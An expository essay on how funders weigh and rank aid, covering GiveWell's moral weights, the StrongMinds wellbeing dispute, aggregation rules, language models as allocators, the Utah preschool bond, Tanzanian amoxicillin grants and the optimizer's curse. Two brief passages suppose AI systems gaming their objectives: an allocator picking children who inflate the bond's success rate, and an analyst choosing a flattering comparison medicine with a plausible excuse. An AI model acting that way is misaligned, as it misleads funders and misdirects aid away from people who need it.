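GiveWell publishes its weights in units of the value of doubling one person's consumption for one year. Averting the death of a newborn counts for 84 units, that of a five-year-old for 134, that of a forty-year-old for 86 and that of a person over eighty for 12. Preventing a lifetime of disability from clubfoot, a deformity that doctors can correct in infancy, counts for 30.

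GiveWell gives an example of three options that cost the same: doubling the income of six very poor households for a year, correcting clubfoot in five children, or preventing one child's death from malaria. If each household has five members, doubling their income is worth 30 units. Correcting clubfoot is worth 150, and saving a five-year-old from malaria is worth 134. The clubfoot figure depends on a weight of 2.3 for each year of healthy life lost to disability. If that weight were 2.0, correcting clubfoot would be worth about 130, and saving the child would be worth the most.

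Until 2019, GiveWell set its weights mainly by taking the median of its staff's answers. The staff knew little about the lives of the people affected, and the weights could change when employees joined or left. GiveWell therefore paid the research organisation IDinsight to interview about 1,820 people living in extreme poverty in Kenya and Ghana. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes the two main methods.

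In one, interviewers described a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years and a medicine that would cut this to 15, then asked what respondents would pay for the medicine. The average was $204 for a child under five. Dividing $204 by the reduction in risk, 0.005, gives a value of about $41,000 per life. In the other, respondents chose between two programmes for their community, one that saved more lives and one that gave $1,000 in cash to more families. Interviewers raised the number of cash transfers to see when people would switch to the cash programme.

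| Source of weights | Death of a child under 5 | Death of an older person |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Survey, willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choice between programmes | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell's revised starting point | 100 | 100 |

Unlike the staff, survey respondents valued children's lives more than adults' lives. This disagreement is a good reason to ask the people affected, but the exact numbers are much less reliable. Only about a third of respondents could say whether a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than one of 2 in 1,000. In early pilots, making the imaginary vaccine thirty times as effective only doubled what people would pay for it. If people will pay roughly the same for a small or a large reduction in risk, the calculated value of a life depends largely on which reduction the researcher asks about.

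The problem with the programme choices was that about 38% of respondents chose to save lives every time, even against $10 million in cash. Some explained that life is sacred and cannot be compared with money. Their answers pushed the average up sharply, but averaging treats their refusal to trade as a very high price, which is a view they rejected. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports new pilots in 2025, in which researchers gave people more time to think and checked their understanding more thoroughly. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents still refused any amount of cash, and almost everyone refused when the alternative was access to family planning for a young woman.

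According to IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences*, fully adopting the survey results would have moved charities that save young children up GiveWell's list and cash transfers down. GiveWell partly adopted them, setting the weight at 100 for both children and adults, and then used a survey of about 70 large donors to adjust the weights by age. It calls the result unsatisfactory and "ad hoc". That description is fair, but GiveWell has published the numbers, so anyone who disagrees can substitute their own and see which grants would change.

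GiveWell has since started using a second set of weights for a small part of its budget. In September 2025 it set aside up to $10 million for programmes that raise incomes, compared with the $397 million it directed in total in 2024. It judges these programmes as if saving a life were worth about 50 income doublings instead of about 100. The experiment lets GiveWell act on a moral view that some of its donors, staff and recipients hold, without averaging that view with its own.

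### How wellbeing units changed a ranking

Another approach measures every benefit by how people rate their own lives. A *WELLBY* (wellbeing-adjusted life year) is a gain of one point for one person for one year on a life-satisfaction scale from 0 to 10. The Happier Lives Institute, a charity evaluator, promotes this unit. Its *Estimating moral weights* (2020) uses WELLBYs to value GiveWell's two main outcomes, higher consumption and deaths averted.

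The choice of unit mattered most for StrongMinds, a charity that treats depression through group therapy in Uganda and Zambia. Its main benefit is making people feel better, which GiveWell's standard weights capture poorly. In 2021 the Happier Lives Institute estimated that StrongMinds was 12 times as cost-effective as giving people cash. After adding benefits to the rest of the household, the institute estimated 77 WELLBYs per $1,000, close to its estimate of 81 for the Against Malaria Foundation, one of GiveWell's top charities. GiveWell then made its own estimate in WELLBYs.

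| Estimate for StrongMinds | WELLBYs per person treated | Cost per person | WELLBYs per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happier Lives Institute, before GiveWell's review | 13.2 | $170 | 77 |
| GiveWell, March 2023 | 1.8 | $105 | 17 |
| Happier Lives Institute, reply in 2023 | 10.5 | about $170 | 62 |
| Happier Lives Institute, since November 2024 | 1.8 | $45 | 40 |

GiveWell put the malaria charity at 70, so it estimated that StrongMinds was about a quarter as cost-effective. Its range for StrongMinds was wide, from 3 to 57. Its reductions were mostly judgement calls. It multiplied the effect by 0.8 because patients may tell interviewers what they want to hear, by 0.85 because journals favour positive results, and by 0.75 because programmes tend to do worse outside trials.

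The largest disagreement was about how much other members of the household benefited. The Happier Lives Institute had assumed that each gained 53% as much as the woman in therapy, based on three studies of families in which a child was ill or had been in a car accident. In one of those studies, the parents' depression had worsened. GiveWell guessed 15%. The institute's *Response to GiveWell's assessment of StrongMinds* (2023) said that only 5% of GiveWell's total reduction had clear support in the evidence, though it found another 45% or so plausible.

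The Happier Lives Institute later reviewed 84 randomised trials of psychotherapy in poorer countries. It now uses 16% for other household members and 1.80 WELLBYs per person treated, almost exactly GiveWell's figures. The remaining gap comes from cost, because StrongMinds now treats people for much less. The two estimates could agree by luck, since each is the product of so many uncertain numbers, but the new review gives GiveWell's rough discounts more support than they had in 2023.

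The comparison with malaria nets also depends on a moral judgement that more trials of therapy cannot settle. The institute's calculation valued a death averted at

$$(4.95 - N) \times 50 \text{ WELLBYs},$$

where 4.95 is average life satisfaction, 50 is the number of years gained, and $N$ is the *neutral point*, the score at which being alive is no better than being dead. With $N = 0.5$ and a cost of $3,000 per death averted, nets produce about 74 WELLBYs per $1,000, plus about 6 for the grief they prevent and the income they add. If $N = 3$, the total falls to about 39, just below the latest figure for StrongMinds. Some philosophers hold that death is not bad for the person who dies. On that view only the 6 remain, and StrongMinds wins even with GiveWell's estimate of 17.

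GiveWell used 0.5, and the institute complained that this favoured saving lives. So using a single unit still requires a moral judgment about how to weigh therapy against survival. That judgment is contained in $N$, where a reader of the final ranking is less likely to notice it.

### Sums, products and floors

An allocator that scores options on several dimensions has to combine the scores. A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, so a large enough gain on one dimension can make up for any loss on another. A *product* multiplies the scores together, which penalises a low score on any dimension and rules out options that score zero on one. A *floor* sets a minimum on one dimension, and no gain on another can make up for falling below it.

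Consider three clinics that a funder scores from 0 to 10 on health gains and on how well they reach remote villages.

| Clinic | Health | Reach | Sum | Product | Meets a floor of 5 on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 | No |
| B | 7 | 4 | 11 | 28 | No |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | Yes |

With the same scores, the funder can arrive at A by using the sum, B by using the product, or C by using the floor, which rules out the other two.

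In 2025 B Lab, the non-profit that certifies companies as "B Corps", replaced its total score with minimum requirements in each of seven areas, including fair work, human rights and climate action. Previously, a company needed 80 out of a possible 200 points and could offset weak treatment of workers with a strong environmental record. Minimum requirements make sense for a certificate, since a shopper who sees the logo may assume that the company is decent in every respect. But a certifier can approve every company that passes, while a funder that can afford six grants and has thirty qualifying applicants still has to rank them.

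A floor implies weights even when none are stated. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves this for rules that maximise people's total welfare while guaranteeing each person a minimum. Such a rule chooses the same outcome as a rule that has no guarantee but gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. In the clinic example, the floor leads the funder to choose C. With a weighted sum, the funder would choose C only if it counted reach more than twice as much as health. If clinic B had scored 9 on health, the same floor would have implied counting reach more than four times as much. A funder can have good reasons to set one, but it should work out how much it gives up to keep the floor.

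When two ratings disagree, differences in the underlying scores may matter more than differences in how those scores are weighted. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, and found an average correlation of only 0.54 between their ratings. Differences in measurement explained 56% of the disagreement, as when one agency judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. Differences in scope, meaning which topics an agency covers, explained 38%, and differences in weights explained 6%.

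Most of the gap between 77 and 17 in the StrongMinds dispute also came from measurement. Weights are still important in philanthropy. ESG agencies combine many related topics, so changing the weight on one may barely move the total. GiveWell, however, compares saving lives with raising incomes, and its staff's weight for a young child's life was less than a sixth of the highest weight from the survey.

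### When a language model chooses the trade-off

If an allocator's instructions do not specify a trade-off, a language model will still make one. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the Chinese technology company Tencent, tested how 20 models did this. Each model handed out tasks, one at a time, to twelve recipients, which were smaller language models of unequal ability. The researchers treated each task as a job opportunity. They ran 63 simulations, each with 50 questions in mathematics or general knowledge on which the same recipients tended to do well.

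Efficiency was the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing them. Fairness was one minus the *Gini coefficient*, a standard measure of inequality, so a score of 1 meant that everyone received the same number of tasks. The final score was fairness multiplied by efficiency. An allocator that sent every task to the best recipient would be efficient but unfair, while sharing tasks equally would waste many of them on weak recipients.

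| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Favour the recipients with the best record | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| Best model (DeepSeek-V3) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random assignment | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Lowest-scoring model (GPT-5-High) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Random assignment outscored 15 of the 20 models, and the two simple rules at the top of the table each outscored all 20. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a utilitarian bias, meaning that they favour total output over equality. Their data also fit the explanation that the models allocate poorly. An allocator that used the efficient rule in 45% of the simulations and the equal rule in the rest would average about 0.64 for fairness and 76 for efficiency, better than every model on both measures. The models were therefore not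 simply giving up equality to gain output, because they could have achieved more of both.

Part of the reason is that several highly rated models relied on the ability ratings they received at the start and gave less weight to how recipients performed. The models also had only the three most recent rounds to work from, while the simple rules used running totals.

The finding that random assignment beats most models depends partly on the scoring formula. Multiplying fairness by efficiency is itself a choice of weights, because it treats a 10% gain in either as equally good. In a rough recalculation from the published averages, random assignment beats all 20 models if fairness counts double (fairness squared times efficiency), but only two if fairness counts half (the square root of fairness times efficiency). The plain product of the averages gives 12, not 15, probably because the researchers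 calculated scores within each simulation first.

The wording of the instructions also changed the trade-off. The researchers tried four kinds of persuasion on ten of the models. Threatening a penalty for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by about 6 points, and promising a reward for equality had a similar effect. Appeals to social norms or to fairness as a value had much smaller effects. The threat affected Claude Sonnet 4 most, raising its fairness by 0.23 and lowering its efficiency by 18 points. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of explanation reduced its fairness from 0.59 to 0.45.

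All 20 models date from 2025 or earlier, so their ranking is weak evidence about the systems now on sale. Their sensitivity to wording is more relevant to a funder, because an employee who shortens a prompt to save money could change who gets funded without realising it. Newer models may be less sensitive, but a funder can reduce the risk with any model by calculating the trade-off in ordinary code and using the language model only to read applications.

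### Whose weights count

Writing the weights into code still leaves the question of who should choose them. GiveWell has consulted its staff, its donors and people who resemble its recipients, and the groups gave different answers. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried to combine the views of such groups directly. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food and decides which local organisation receives each donation.

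Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance, local poverty and the time since their last donation. The researchers used the answers to build a model of each person's priorities, which that person could inspect and correct. For every new donation, each model ranked the possible recipients, and a *Borda count* combined the rankings. This voting rule gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. The participants also decided how much each group's votes should count, and gave the charity's staff close to half of the total weight.

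The people in Pittsburgh could see how the system combined their views. Developers of language models often apply a similar rule without choosing it. They commonly train a model on many people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and pool them as if they came from one person. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that if the people differ in ways the training data do not record, the pooled result acts like a Borda count, as Nowak explains in the paper on AllotNet.

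Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer programme A to programme B, while A would ruin the other 40%. A wins a vote between the two by 60 to 40, because the vote doesn't measure how much the outcome matters to each person. Now suppose there is a third programme, C. The majority ranks the three A, B, C, and the minority ranks them B, C, A. With two points for first place and one for second, A averages 1.2 points, B averages 1.4 and C averages 0.4. Adding C has changed the winner from A to B, even though nobody ranks C first.

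Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse the same problem by describing each decision rule by its total effect on people, which they call its *impact*. Let the vector $\psi$ list how much of each feature a rule delivers, and let $\theta_n$ list how much person $n$ values each feature. That person's welfare is then $\theta_n^\top \psi$, and the planner chooses the achievable $\psi$ that maximises

$$\sum_n w_n\, \theta_n^\top \psi .$$

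The weights $w_n$ set how much each person counts. In pooled training, nobody states them explicitly. The researchers show that pooled training has the same average effect as answering each question with the choice of a person picked at random from those who supplied the training judgements. A group that supplies few judgements therefore gets little influence, and whoever recruited the participants effectively set the weights.

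Asking people how strongly they feel is an obvious remedy, but it gives them a reason to exaggerate. Counting only which side each person takes on each question removes that incentive, but it lets a majority with a mild preference defeat a minority with a great deal at stake. The researchers prove that the resulting loss of welfare can be arbitrarily large, though in practice it may be modest. The loss was limited in the Pittsburgh data because people mostly agreed about which features made a recipient more deserving and differed over how much each one mattered. In a dataset of 2,387 people's preferences about chatbot answers, disagreements went deeper, and some people ended up worse off than if the system had chosen at random. Setting a floor on each person's welfare prevented that but lowered average welfare. The researchers leave open who should set the weights and floors.

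AllotNet, the system that Nowak proposes for humanitarian aid, is designed to keep disagreements visible. It will learn from a survey in six languages in which each participant works through 27 dilemmas about who should receive scarce aid. The model contains eight sets of weights over seven ethical criteria. Apart from a small correction, it scores an option $x$ for a participant with background $c$ as

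$$u(x \mid c) = \sum_{k=1}^{8} g_k(c)\; \beta_k^\top x ,$$

where $\beta_k$ is the $k$th set of weights and $g_k(c)$ is the share it receives. Two cultures that disagree can therefore have different weights, and an outsider could in principle read both.

Nowak has not yet trained the model on real judgements. The survey had collected 206 responses from 12 people, but Nowak set them all aside as internal testing. Nowak instead invented a population with known moral views, generated 104 million responses from it, and checked whether the model could recover those views. The model passed all sixteen tests and put the seven criteria in the right order. Simulation is a sensible way to find faults in a method before using it, since real moral judgements come with no known answers to check the model against. The results show that AllotNet can learn the views of people who behave like the simulated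 ones, but real participants may contradict themselves or refuse the premise, as many did in Kenya and Ghana.

Even if AllotNet were well trained, someone would have to decide which participants' weights apply to a given aid budget. People in a donor's country and people in a refugee camp may well give different answers, and the formula can represent either set. Nowak intends a person to set the weights and review the resulting queue of households. Outsiders cannot yet examine the choice of weights, because Nowak is withholding the names of the seven criteria until August 2030 to avoid influencing future participants. That may be good practice for a survey, but an agency that used the system before then could not tell families which criteria had determined their place in the queue.

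## Estimating what the money changed

GiveWell's weight of 134 for saving a five-year-old applies only if the child would otherwise have died. So before an allocator can use any weight, it needs the *counterfactual*: what would have happened to the same people over the same period without the funding. Take a job-training course:

- With the course, 90 of 100 trainees found work.
- Without it, 90 of the same 100 would have found work.

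The outcome is excellent and the impact is zero. The evaluator has to estimate the second line.

### Four ways to estimate a counterfactual

In a *randomised trial*, researchers hold a lottery to decide who gets the programme. The winners and losers then differ only by chance, so the losers' average outcome is a good estimate of how the winners would have done without help. This is the strongest method and usually the most expensive. Researchers have to track down and survey people who received nothing, sometimes for years, and a trial of an aid programme can easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Funders therefore often reuse the results of old trials. For example, GiveWell extrapolates from an earlier trial in its estimate for New Incentives, which pays Nigerian caregivers small sums to get children vaccinated (*Looking Back to Give Better*, 2026).

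A *staggered rollout* reaches some districts before others, so an analyst can compare districts that already have the programme with those that don't yet have it, as GiveWell recently did for malaria nets. If a government survey already covers both groups, the comparison mainly requires the analyst's time. The method fails if officials start with districts that were improving anyway.

A *comparison series* tracks something the programme did not target, such as the stock of other medicines in the same clinics. Adding a few questions to an existing survey costs little, but the analyst has to assume that the targeted and comparison series would have moved together without the programme.

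*Expert judgement* means asking people who know the programme what would have happened without the money. It takes a few interviews and perhaps some travel. Experts can describe causes that no survey covers, but they may misremember, and some want the funding to continue.

This order reflects how much the analyst has to assume, but a careful comparison can still give a more reliable estimate than a trial that lost track of half its participants.

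### The Utah preschool bond

In 2013 Goldman Sachs and the investor J.B. Pritzker agreed to put up $7 million for preschool places for low-income children around Salt Lake City. The deal was a social impact bond that paid investors for children who stayed out of special education. The state pays schools extra for each pupil in special education, so keeping a child out of it would save public money. The contract therefore needed a way to identify children who would have ended up in special education without the preschool.

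Dubno, Innocenti and Terpstra report in *Investing in Our Future* that each child took a picture vocabulary test on entering preschool. Those who scored at least two standard deviations below the national average formed the high-risk group. About 3% of American children score that low, but 20–25% of children in earlier preschool classes in the local Granite School District had done so. For every grade from kindergarten to sixth in which a high-risk child did not need special education, investors would receive 95% of the state's extra payment. That payment was $2,607 for the first year's intake, so one child who never needed special education could earn the investors about $17,300 over seven years.

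The designers assumed that 95% of the high-risk children were likely to struggle at school and be referred for a special education assessment. Their confidence came from an earlier study in Granite, which Crim's *When Solid Data Leads to Action* summarises. Of 737 low-income children who attended the district's preschool, 238 had very low scores, and only 11 of those had used special education by the end of the study. Crim, who led United Way of Salt Lake, the charity that managed the bond, credited preschool with keeping the other 95% out of special education. But a test that was bad at predicting special education would have produced the same numbers. The study had no group of low scorers who stayed at home, so its results cannot show which explanation is right.

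In its first year, the bond paid for 595 children, 110 of them high-risk. Only one of the 110 needed special education in kindergarten. The sponsors reported savings of $281,550 (Spencer, 2018, *Wall Street sees preschool as an investment opportunity when local governments don't*). Wood (2015) put the first cheque to investors at $267,000, 95% of that amount.

Nine early-education experts then reviewed the figures for the New York Times. According to K-12 Dive, they concluded that the 99% success rate rested on a "faulty assumption" and overstated what the investment had achieved. The table shows how much depends on that assumption by changing only the number of children who would have needed special education without preschool. The one actual placement and the $267,000 payment stay fixed.

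| Children who would have needed special education, out of 110 | Placements prevented | Paid per placement prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 109 | $2,450 |
| 81 | 80 | $3,340 |
| 11 | 10 | $26,700 |
| 1 | 0 | Nothing prevented |

The second row uses the best outside evidence that Dubno and colleagues offer, a study that applied the same cut-off to a different language test. In that study, 74% of low scorers were in special education at some point between roughly second and fourth grade. The sample may have been unusual, because 34% of the children who scored above the cut-off were in special education too. The third and fourth rows are only illustrations.

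Dubno and colleagues later compared the high-risk children with all low-income children in Utah. The high-risk group used special education less from kindergarten to second grade, and about as much from third grade to sixth. This could be a good result, because children with very low vocabulary scores should need more help than the average low-income child. The test picked up some risk, since high-risk children entered special education more often than the other children in the programme. But if staff identified a child as needing special education during preschool, the project dropped that child from the group it tracked. The statewide figures had no such exclusion, which biases the comparison in the project's favour.

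None of this affected the payments, which depended on the original assumption. Investors reached their maximum return on the second intake, 7.26% a year, by the time the children were in fifth grade. They reached the maximum on the third intake, 7.19% a year, before the end of sixth grade.

The sponsors answered the critics. Crim said that local and national experts had vetted the method, and that the Times had compared Utah's poor children with children of all incomes. Dugger, in *A Second – and Congratulatory – Opinion*, added that an experiment had not been possible. Dugger also said that nobody had an incentive to keep a child out of special education, because only the evaluator had the scores and schools did not know which children were in the high-risk group. That is a good defence against a charge of cheating, but the bond could overpay investors even if everyone recorded the figures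 honestly.

Utah also had no way to identify children who had never attended preschool, so the evaluator could not build a comparison group from state records. But the children the bond paid for came from a waiting list. If the list held more children than the bond could pay for, a lottery would have created a comparison group, and the state could have followed both groups through the special education records it was already sending to the evaluator.

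Dubno and colleagues argue that the financing was only a tool for getting more children into preschool, and it did that well. It paid for 2,681 children to attend, and by 2023 Utah was spending $12 million a year on preschool, half of it from a federal fund. Their argument supports the decision to spend the money, but it doesn't make the success rate more credible.

The same contract would be a dangerous objective for an AI allocator. A system maximising successes per dollar would look for children who score badly on the vocabulary test but are unlikely to need special education. A bright child who speaks little English would fit, and pupils in Granite speak nearly 200 languages at home. Dugger replies that children learning two languages who are behind in one are typically behind in both. That may be true on average, but an allocator that chooses its own candidates would search for the exceptions.

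### Amoxicillin in Tanzania

It is even harder to estimate what a government would have done on its own. Between 2016 and 2022 GiveWell recommended about $13 million in grants to Results for Development, a non-profit that helped Tanzania's health ministry stock amoxicillin tablets, the standard treatment for childhood pneumonia. A UNICEF supply contract had run out in 2016. Results for Development first bought the drug for the ministry, then moved towards advising it on forecasting demand and buying the drug itself.

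GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) reports that the share of government health facilities with the tablets in stock rose from 48% in March 2017 to 90% in March 2022. An independent firm surveyed a random sample of facilities, at first in person and later by phone. There was no survey before the first shipment because GiveWell thought it would be unethical to withhold medicine from sick children while measuring a baseline.

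The ministry already wanted to stock more amoxicillin, so it might have managed some of this increase alone. To estimate how much, the surveys also covered medicines the grants did not target. Over the full five years, amoxicillin gained 42 percentage points and co-trimoxazole, another antibiotic, gained 19. A malaria treatment gained only 3, but it started at 97%. These figures suggest the grants made a difference, particularly in the early years when Results for Development was buying the amoxicillin.

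The firm added four medicines to the surveys in May 2020. The table compares amoxicillin with these four and with co-trimoxazole from then on. The last column shows amoxicillin's change minus each medicine's change, which is the effect an analyst would report using that medicine as the comparison.

| Medicine | May 2020 | March 2022 | Change (points) | Implied effect of the grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
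| Amoxicillin tablets | 80% | 90% | +10 | |
| Zinc and rehydration salts | 69% | 59% | −10 | +20 |
| Benzylpenicillin | 84% | 90% | +6 | +4 |
| Iron and folic acid | 76% | 90% | +14 | −4 |
| Co-trimoxazole | 70% | 92% | +22 | −12 |
| Paracetamol | 62% | 99% | +37 | −27 |

Zinc and rehydration salts, which treat diarrhoea, are arguably the fairest comparison because they lost their outside funding when the same UNICEF contract ended. This comparison also makes the grants look most effective. GiveWell admits that it should have chosen a comparison medicine in advance, and notes that the ministry could buy zinc and salts separately instead of in a joint pack. If it did, the fall in joint packs would exaggerate the grants' effect.

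An AI analyst could try hundreds of comparisons in an afternoon. If its objective rewarded it for finding impact, it would probably settle on something like the zinc packs and give a plausible reason for it. Funders can prevent this by committing to a comparison before anyone sees the data.

GiveWell also used expert judgement. Its researcher Adam Salisbury went to Tanzania and met the ministry's chief pharmacist for the drug without Results for Development present. The ministry had been forecasting demand from past use, which understates demand when clinics keep running out. With help from Results for Development, the ministry added data on population and pneumonia, and its forecast rose by 35%. This specific account of how advice could have put more medicine on shelves deserves more weight than general praise, but it doesn't show how soon the ministry would have corrected the forecast by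 itself.

GiveWell would make the grants again. Its best guess is that they did 9 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, with estimates of 2 times in its pessimistic scenario and 13 times in its optimistic one.

### Comparing programmes with cash

A programme can have an impact and still be a poor use of money. Suppose a $300 training course raises someone's income by $50 a year. The course works compared with doing nothing, but the funder could have given the person the $300 instead. Evaluators can detect a poor use of money by comparing the programme with a default use of the same amount.

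The economists Craig McIntosh and Andrew Zeitlin ran randomised trials in Rwanda that compared programmes funded by the American aid agency USAID with cash grants of about the same cost. One trial, in 248 villages, tested a package of nutrition, hygiene and savings support. After about a year, families in the programme had saved more, but their children's diets and growth had not improved. Cash of equal cost did not improve them either, though it helped families pay off debt and buy productive assets. Only a much larger transfer, of more than $500 per household, improved diets and children's height. In a second trial, job training for young people raised their working hours and savings, but cash of equal cost did better on several economic measures and worse only on business knowledge.

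In the nutrition trial, the programme was better for savings and cash was better for debts and assets, so a funder still needs weights for these outcomes to choose between them. But both trials are a harder test of a programme than a comparison with nothing would be.

GiveWell builds a default into its *benchmark multiple*, which is the good a programme does per dollar divided by a fixed reference value. In 2025 GiveWell generally considered grants only if it expected them to reach at least 8 times the benchmark, and the money it granted averaged about 16 times.

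The benchmark came from an old estimate of how much good it does to give cash to very poor households. In 2024 GiveWell concluded that cash does three to four times as much good as it had thought, but it kept the benchmark unchanged to keep old and new estimates comparable. So a grant at 8 times the benchmark is only two to three times as good as cash by GiveWell's current estimate. The best guess for Tanzania is also two to three times as good as cash, and the pessimistic scenario is worse than cash. An AI system that interpreted "8x" as "eight times better than cash" would badly overrate the programme.

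### Predicting who gains most

An allocator that chooses people instead of programmes needs a counterfactual for each person. Suppose a job centre has one training place and three applicants.

| Applicant | Chance of work without training | Chance of work with training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| B | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| C | 85% | 90% | 5 points |

B gains six times as much from the place as either A or C. But a model that predicts who is worst off without help would select A, and one that predicts who will succeed would select C, as would a training provider that is creaming.

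In symbols, let $Y^1$ be a person's outcome with the programme and $Y^0$ the outcome without it. A model of need estimates $\mathbb{E}[Y^0 \mid x]$, the average outcome without help among people with features $x$, and a model of success estimates $\mathbb{E}[Y^1 \mid x]$. The gain is the *treatment effect*,

$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y^1 - Y^0 \mid x].$$

Accuracy at either of the first two tasks does not guarantee accuracy at the third. A bigger model also cannot make up for missing data. If everyone in the job centre's files took the course, the files contain nothing about the middle column of chances, however many people they cover. A language model that has read published trials of similar courses could guess those chances, and its guess would count as expert judgement.

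Many allocation systems are designed to predict need. The Ethiopian objective, for example, counted the poor households that received payments. Such an objective is adequate if everyone gains about equally, or if the planner values reaching the worst-off for its own sake.

*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) tests how far need and gain diverge among people who received cash in rural Kenya. According to the 2022 working paper, the data covered 4,749 eligible households, and researchers had randomly varied when the cash arrived. They used this variation and a generalised random forest, a machine-learning method, to estimate how poor each household would have been without the money and how much the money would change. They then compared two groups, which could overlap: the half of households with the greatest predicted deprivation and the half with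 the largest predicted gains.

Without the transfer, people in the most deprived half consumed 45% less than people in the half that gained most. But the cash raised consumption 64% more in the half that gained most than in the most deprived half. Household size was by far the best predictor of both deprivation and gain. Larger households were better off to begin with and gained more, while households headed by young or old people were more likely to be deprived. An allocator that chose recipients purely by gain would therefore tend to pass over elderly people living alone.

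Whether that is right depends on the objective. Haushofer and colleagues score a payment to a household by how much it raises welfare,

$$W(Y^0 + \Delta) - W(Y^0),$$

where $\Delta$ is the household's gain and $W$ is a function that gives extra weight to gains for poorer people. A rough calculation from the two averages shows how much the shape of $W$ matters. If a dollar counts the same for everyone, the group that gains most comes out 64% ahead. If the value of a dollar falls in proportion to consumption ($\rho = 1$ in the formula from the Ethiopian study), the deprived group is about 10% ahead. With the Ethiopian study's $\rho = 3$, it is ahead by more than three to one.

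The researchers' own calculation is better because it works household by household, and it favours targeting by gain more strongly. For a range of preferences that includes roughly the $\rho = 1$ case, their planner selected at least as many of the households that gained most as of the most deprived. The published version concludes that targeting by deprivation alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive". Some planners have such preferences and can reasonably keep targeting the poorest.

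The result comes from one programme in one part of Kenya, and the researchers cite a study of cash transfers in Niger that found no such conflict. They also suggest that a funder could give cash to those who can use it best while working to remove whatever stops the poorest from benefiting as much.

Other work also finds that need does not reliably predict how much people gain. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2025), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed an experiment that reminded more than 53,000 American college students to renew their financial aid applications. Targeting the students least likely to renew, who might seem to need reminders most, worked badly. Reminders had the largest effect on students with a moderate chance of renewing, perhaps because the others would have renewed anyway or had problems that a reminder could not solve.

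Targeting aid by expected gain instead of need introduces errors of its own, because a treatment effect is harder to estimate than an outcome. When Haushofer and colleagues repeated their analysis with ordinary regression and with LASSO, a common machine-learning method, both models greatly overestimated the gains for the households they selected. A planner who trusted those estimates would have seen little conflict between helping the poorest and producing the largest gains.

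An allocator may not need a precise estimate of how the money affects each person, since it only has to know who belongs above the cut-off. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Casacuberta and Hardt that learning a good allocation can take less data than estimating how effects vary from person to person. But the data still have to include similar people who did and did not get help. A programme that pays strictly by rank produces no such data. If it held a lottery among applicants close to the cut-off, it could learn how much the money changes for them, with little effect on the people it most wants to reach.

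## Ranking options when the estimates are noisy

Once a funder has an estimate of every grant's value, it can rank the grants and fund them in order until the money runs out. But because the estimates contain errors, the top-ranked grants will on average be worth less than estimated. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Suppose option $i$ has true value $v_i$ and the funder's estimate of it is $u_i$. The estimates are unbiased, so each would average out at the true value if the funder could repeat the exercise many times. Let $w$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is really best. The winner's estimate is never lower than the estimate for $b$, so

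$$\mathbb{E}[u_w] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[u_b] \;=\; v_b \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[v_w].$$

The equality holds because the estimate for $b$ is unbiased, and the last step holds because no option is worth more than $b$. On average, the winner's estimate is therefore at least as high as its true value. The average gap is the funder's expected disappointment, which is positive whenever errors have some chance of putting another option ahead of $b$.

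In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth 0 and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. If the options' values are instead spaced 1 apart, the funder picks the best one 73% of the time, but the estimate for the chosen option is still 0.54 too high on average. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects the 0.22 originally printed for that last figure, attributing the mistake to a fault in the simulation.

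When a funder picks the top-rated grant from a longer list, the grant is likely to be better, but it is also likely to fall further short of its estimate. Suppose the true values of grants and the errors in their estimates both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Options on the list | Average top score | Average true value of that option | Disappointment | Average value of the best option on the list |
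|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

In every row, the true value averages half the score because the score is the sum of a true value and an error that have the same distribution. A score of 4.6 doesn't show which of the two contributed more, so on average each contributed 2.3.

Searching more widely still helps here, since going from 10 options to 10,000 raises the value of the chosen grant from 1.1 to 2.7. But the gap between the grant's score and its actual value grows just as fast, and that gap matters as soon as the funder uses the score for anything besides ranking this one list. For example, a well-studied programme with a known value of 3 would rank below the top option out of 10,000, which scores 5.4 but is worth 2.7.

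### When a wider search stops helping

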